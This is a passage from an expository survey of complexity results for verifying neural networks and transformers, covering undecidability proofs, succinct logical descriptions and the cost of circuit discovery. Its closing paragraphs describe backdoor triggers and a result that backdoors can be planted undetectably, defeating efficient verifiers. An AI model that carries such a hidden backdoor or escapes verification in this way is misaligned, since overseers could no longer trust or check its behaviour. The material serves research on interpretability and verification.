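which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results, so its output reaches 50 only if some choice of letters satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below 50 would solve every puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version that also handles inputs between 0 and 1.

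The class NEXPTIME resembles NP, but the evidence can be exponentially long. A problem of size 100 might need evidence with 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. EXPSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory. Such an algorithm may run for doubly exponential time, which for a problem of size 10 could mean 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. Theorists have proved that the hardest questions in these two classes have no fast algorithm.

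Beyond all these classes are undecidable questions, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### Tilings written as text

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a whole text and answer yes or no, as a spam filter does. They proved that it is undecidable whether such a transformer answers yes to at least one text. Their transformers are idealised in that the text can have any length and each attention step uses only the positions with the highest score.

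The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which has a set of tile types and rules about which types can go side by side and which can go one below another. The player has to build a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting with one given type and ending with another. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because tiles can simulate a computer running a program. Each row records the computer's memory at one moment, the rules allow only correct next steps, and the final tile can appear only if the program finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish.

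A staircase becomes a text if we write its rows one after another. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show how to build a four-layer transformer that checks the text:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position. For example, the fifth tile is in row 3, column 2.
2. The third layer compares each tile with the next one in its row and with the one below it. For a tile in row 3, the one below comes three places later in the text. This layer also checks the first and last tiles.
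3. The fourth layer collects the results, and the transformer says yes only if every check succeeded.

The transformer outputs "yes" for at least one text exactly when the staircase is possible. An algorithm that could decide whether such a text exists for any given transformer would therefore solve every tiling puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

Real transformers use a formula called softmax to spread their attention over many positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a transformer ever outputs yes, even if it has only two attention layers and no information about word order. The proof uses transformers that check equations. For example, suppose one should output yes if x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's in the text and y the number of b's. The text "aaabb" has six symbols, counting an end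 marker. The first layer averages over all six and finds that 3/6 of them are a's. ReLU units keep this value at each a and replace it with 0 elsewhere, so the next average is (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker. Since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1, the transformer outputs yes. No algorithm can decide which equations of this kind, with any number of unknowns, have whole-number solutions, so none can decide which of these transformers ever output yes.

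### Which assumptions fit deployed models

Both proofs need numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) assumes fixed precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer with fixed precision can't spread its attention evenly over longer and longer texts. In one common 16-bit format, an attention weight of one in a hundred million rounds to zero. Deployed models also limit the length of the text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that either restriction makes the question decidable, but answering it can still be very hard.

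| Assumptions | Does any text get a yes? |
|---|---|
| Any length, precision that grows with length | Undecidable |
| Limited length, with work measured against the limit itself | NP-complete |
| Limited length, with work measured against the number of digits in the limit | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed precision | Decidable, but at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME |

The two middle rows describe the same task. They differ because a limit of a million symbols takes only seven digits to write down. With fixed precision, the question is decidable because the network can distinguish only finitely many situations. A very long text must contain stretches that we can cut out without changing the answer, so a search only has to check texts up to a certain length.

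These results describe how the work grows across all networks, so they can't be used to predict how long any particular network would take. For a chatbot with a length limit, trying every input would show whether it has a given property but would take far too long, and the theorems suggest that no shortcut works for every network.

Jiang and colleagues note that transformers can run any computer program once they can write out intermediate steps, as chatbots can. No algorithm can then decide in every case whether a model will ever write a given word. This too depends on unlimited resources, and several results for infinite precision fail for finite precision, according to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026). A chatbot that sees only the latest 1,000 word pieces and always picks the most likely next one must eventually see the same 1,000 pieces again. From then on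 it repeats itself, so a long enough run would show everything it will ever write. An AI agent that can save notes to files and reread them without limit doesn't have to repeat itself, so questions about what such agents will eventually do can be undecidable even if the model inside has fixed precision.

### Descriptions too long to read

Some idealised transformers have an exact equivalent in logic, which might seem to explain completely what they do. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines how long these logical descriptions have to be. It compares fixed-precision transformers that attend to one position at a time with formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses operators such as "previously" and "until".

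Some formulas are easy to read. One LTL formula for the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on requires that the last letter is b, that every b comes straight after an a, and that every a except the first comes straight after a b. Anyone who reads it can predict the network's answer to any string.

Other transformers have no readable formula. A small one can check whether a string counts upwards in binary:

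0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

The transformer compares each number with the one before and accepts a string only if the numbers go up by one each time, from 0000 to 1111. The shortest string it accepts contains 16 numbers. With 20-digit binary numbers, the shortest string would contain about a million, though the transformer would need to be only slightly larger.

Bergsträßer and colleagues then put many such counts one after another and treat each as a row in a tiling. To compare a block with the one above it, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier block with the same binary number. The letters in each row can record the memory of a machine that counts using numbers 2ᴺ digits long. The size of the transformer grows only moderately with N, but the shortest string that passes has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ rows. For N = 10, that is a number with 309 digits.

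An automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and switches between a finite number of states, would have to be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer to accept the same strings. If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, because we can cut out any stretch that returns it to an earlier state. An equivalent automaton therefore needs at least about as many states as there are symbols in the shortest string the transformer accepts, and that string's length is doubly exponential in the transformer's size. The shortest string that satisfies an LTL formula can be exponentially longer than the formula, but no more than that, so an equivalent formula must be exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that an exponentially larger formula is always enough.

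So an exact logical description of a network can exist and still be far too long to read. But the length depends on the language, and a network with an unreadable formula may have a short description in another one. For example, one English sentence can explain the counting transformer, and Bergsträßer and colleagues specify it with a short program in a version of RASP.

Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they translated trained transformers into programs. Their exact translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every attention head creates a new variable from each earlier variable. With four heads per layer, two initial variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and about 550 million after twelve. However, Huang and colleagues could often prune the program to a few lines.

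A language can also be too weak to describe a network. *The Counting Power of Transformers* shows that C-RASP, the language in which Jiang and colleagues verify programs, can compare sums of counts but not their squares. No C-RASP program can therefore describe the transformer that checks whether x² = 2y² + 1.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for the transformers they study, it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string, and also whether two transformers accept the same strings. The second problem matters for proving that a network follows a readable program in every case. These results may not carry over to softmax transformers with fixed precision, which can do no more than the transformers in the proof and possibly less.

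### The cost of finding a circuit

Since exact descriptions can be so long, researchers often look for a small circuit instead. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard this is in multilayer perceptrons, which make up the non-attention layers of a transformer. Deciding whether a network has a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the whole network on one input is NP-complete. If the network has 100 components and the limit is 20, we can check any candidate by running it, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of exactly 20.

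If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking one candidate is hard. The question is then whether there is a circuit whose output agrees with the network's for every input. Questions of this form belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP, and Adolfi and colleagues show that this one is among the hardest in the class. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size for either problem.

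Wurm finds the same difficulty with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. Wurm proves that deciding whether a single trigger works for every input is also among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ when the trigger uses a limited set of values. Predicting the effects of changes to the parameters, which is part of understanding a network, can also be hard. Wurm finds that deciding whether small faults in the parameters could make a network unsafe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks without ReLU, which are easy to verify when the parameters are fixed. Here the difficulty arises because unknown parameters in successive layers multiply one another.

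Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to reach the more modest goal of finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which has at least one component whose removal changes the output. We can find one by removing components in any order until the output changes, then putting the last one back. But the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary, so this guarantee doesn't help people much in understanding the network.

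### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems are about the worst case. A network trained to do useful work may be much easier to analyse than the transformers that researchers designed to check tilings. Verifiers now check the ACAS Xu networks quickly, for example, despite the enormous number of possible cases. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts anything, yet Jiang and colleagues' software needed at most 300 seconds to find and verify a program for each of their benchmarks. Undecidability in general therefore needn't prevent success in ordinary cases, but these problems are small, so we can infer little from them about large language models.

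Huang and colleagues' short programs suggest that training can produce networks that are easy to describe, at least when the networks can handle longer strings than they trained on. Training also seems unlikely to produce the giant counters in Bergsträßer and colleagues' proof, since no training text could be long enough to contain a complete count. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and they suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters and would therefore be easier to verify.

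Other evidence is less encouraging. *The Counting Power of Transformers* describes small transformers trained to judge whether the number of b's in a string was at most the number of a's raised to a given power, from one to five. They were right at least 99% of the time on strings of up to 500 letters, and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. So training can produce, at least approximately, the kind of arithmetic that the undecidability proof relies on. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against the hope that training makes circuits easy to find.

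Small random changes to the parameters do not always make a hard network easy to verify, as Soltanalian (2026) shows for ReLU networks in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Such changes do remove the hard cases for the simplex method, an algorithm for optimisation problems that is slow on specially designed cases but fast on slightly altered ones. Soltanalian's proof uses logic puzzles in which either some choice satisfies all the conditions or every choice breaks at least a tenth of them. The gap between these outcomes is wide enough that adding noise of about 0.0005 to every parameter changes the right answer less than 0.04% of the time. A verifier that was always correct, and fast on average over the noise, would therefore give a fast randomised method for NP-complete puzzles, which most theorists think is impossible. But the proof starts from specially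 designed networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

A verifier can avoid these limits by sometimes returning no answer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that their undecidability theorem doesn't rule out such incomplete methods, and all the existing methods they discuss for verifying transformers are incomplete. When such a method fails to certify a network, engineers don't know whether the network is unsafe or the method is too weak, but they can change the network and try again.

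This is less helpful if the network comes from someone who wants to hide something. Wurm describes a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network as free of backdoors. If the verifier is also efficient, it must fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks too, because otherwise its certificates could be used to tell the two kinds apart.
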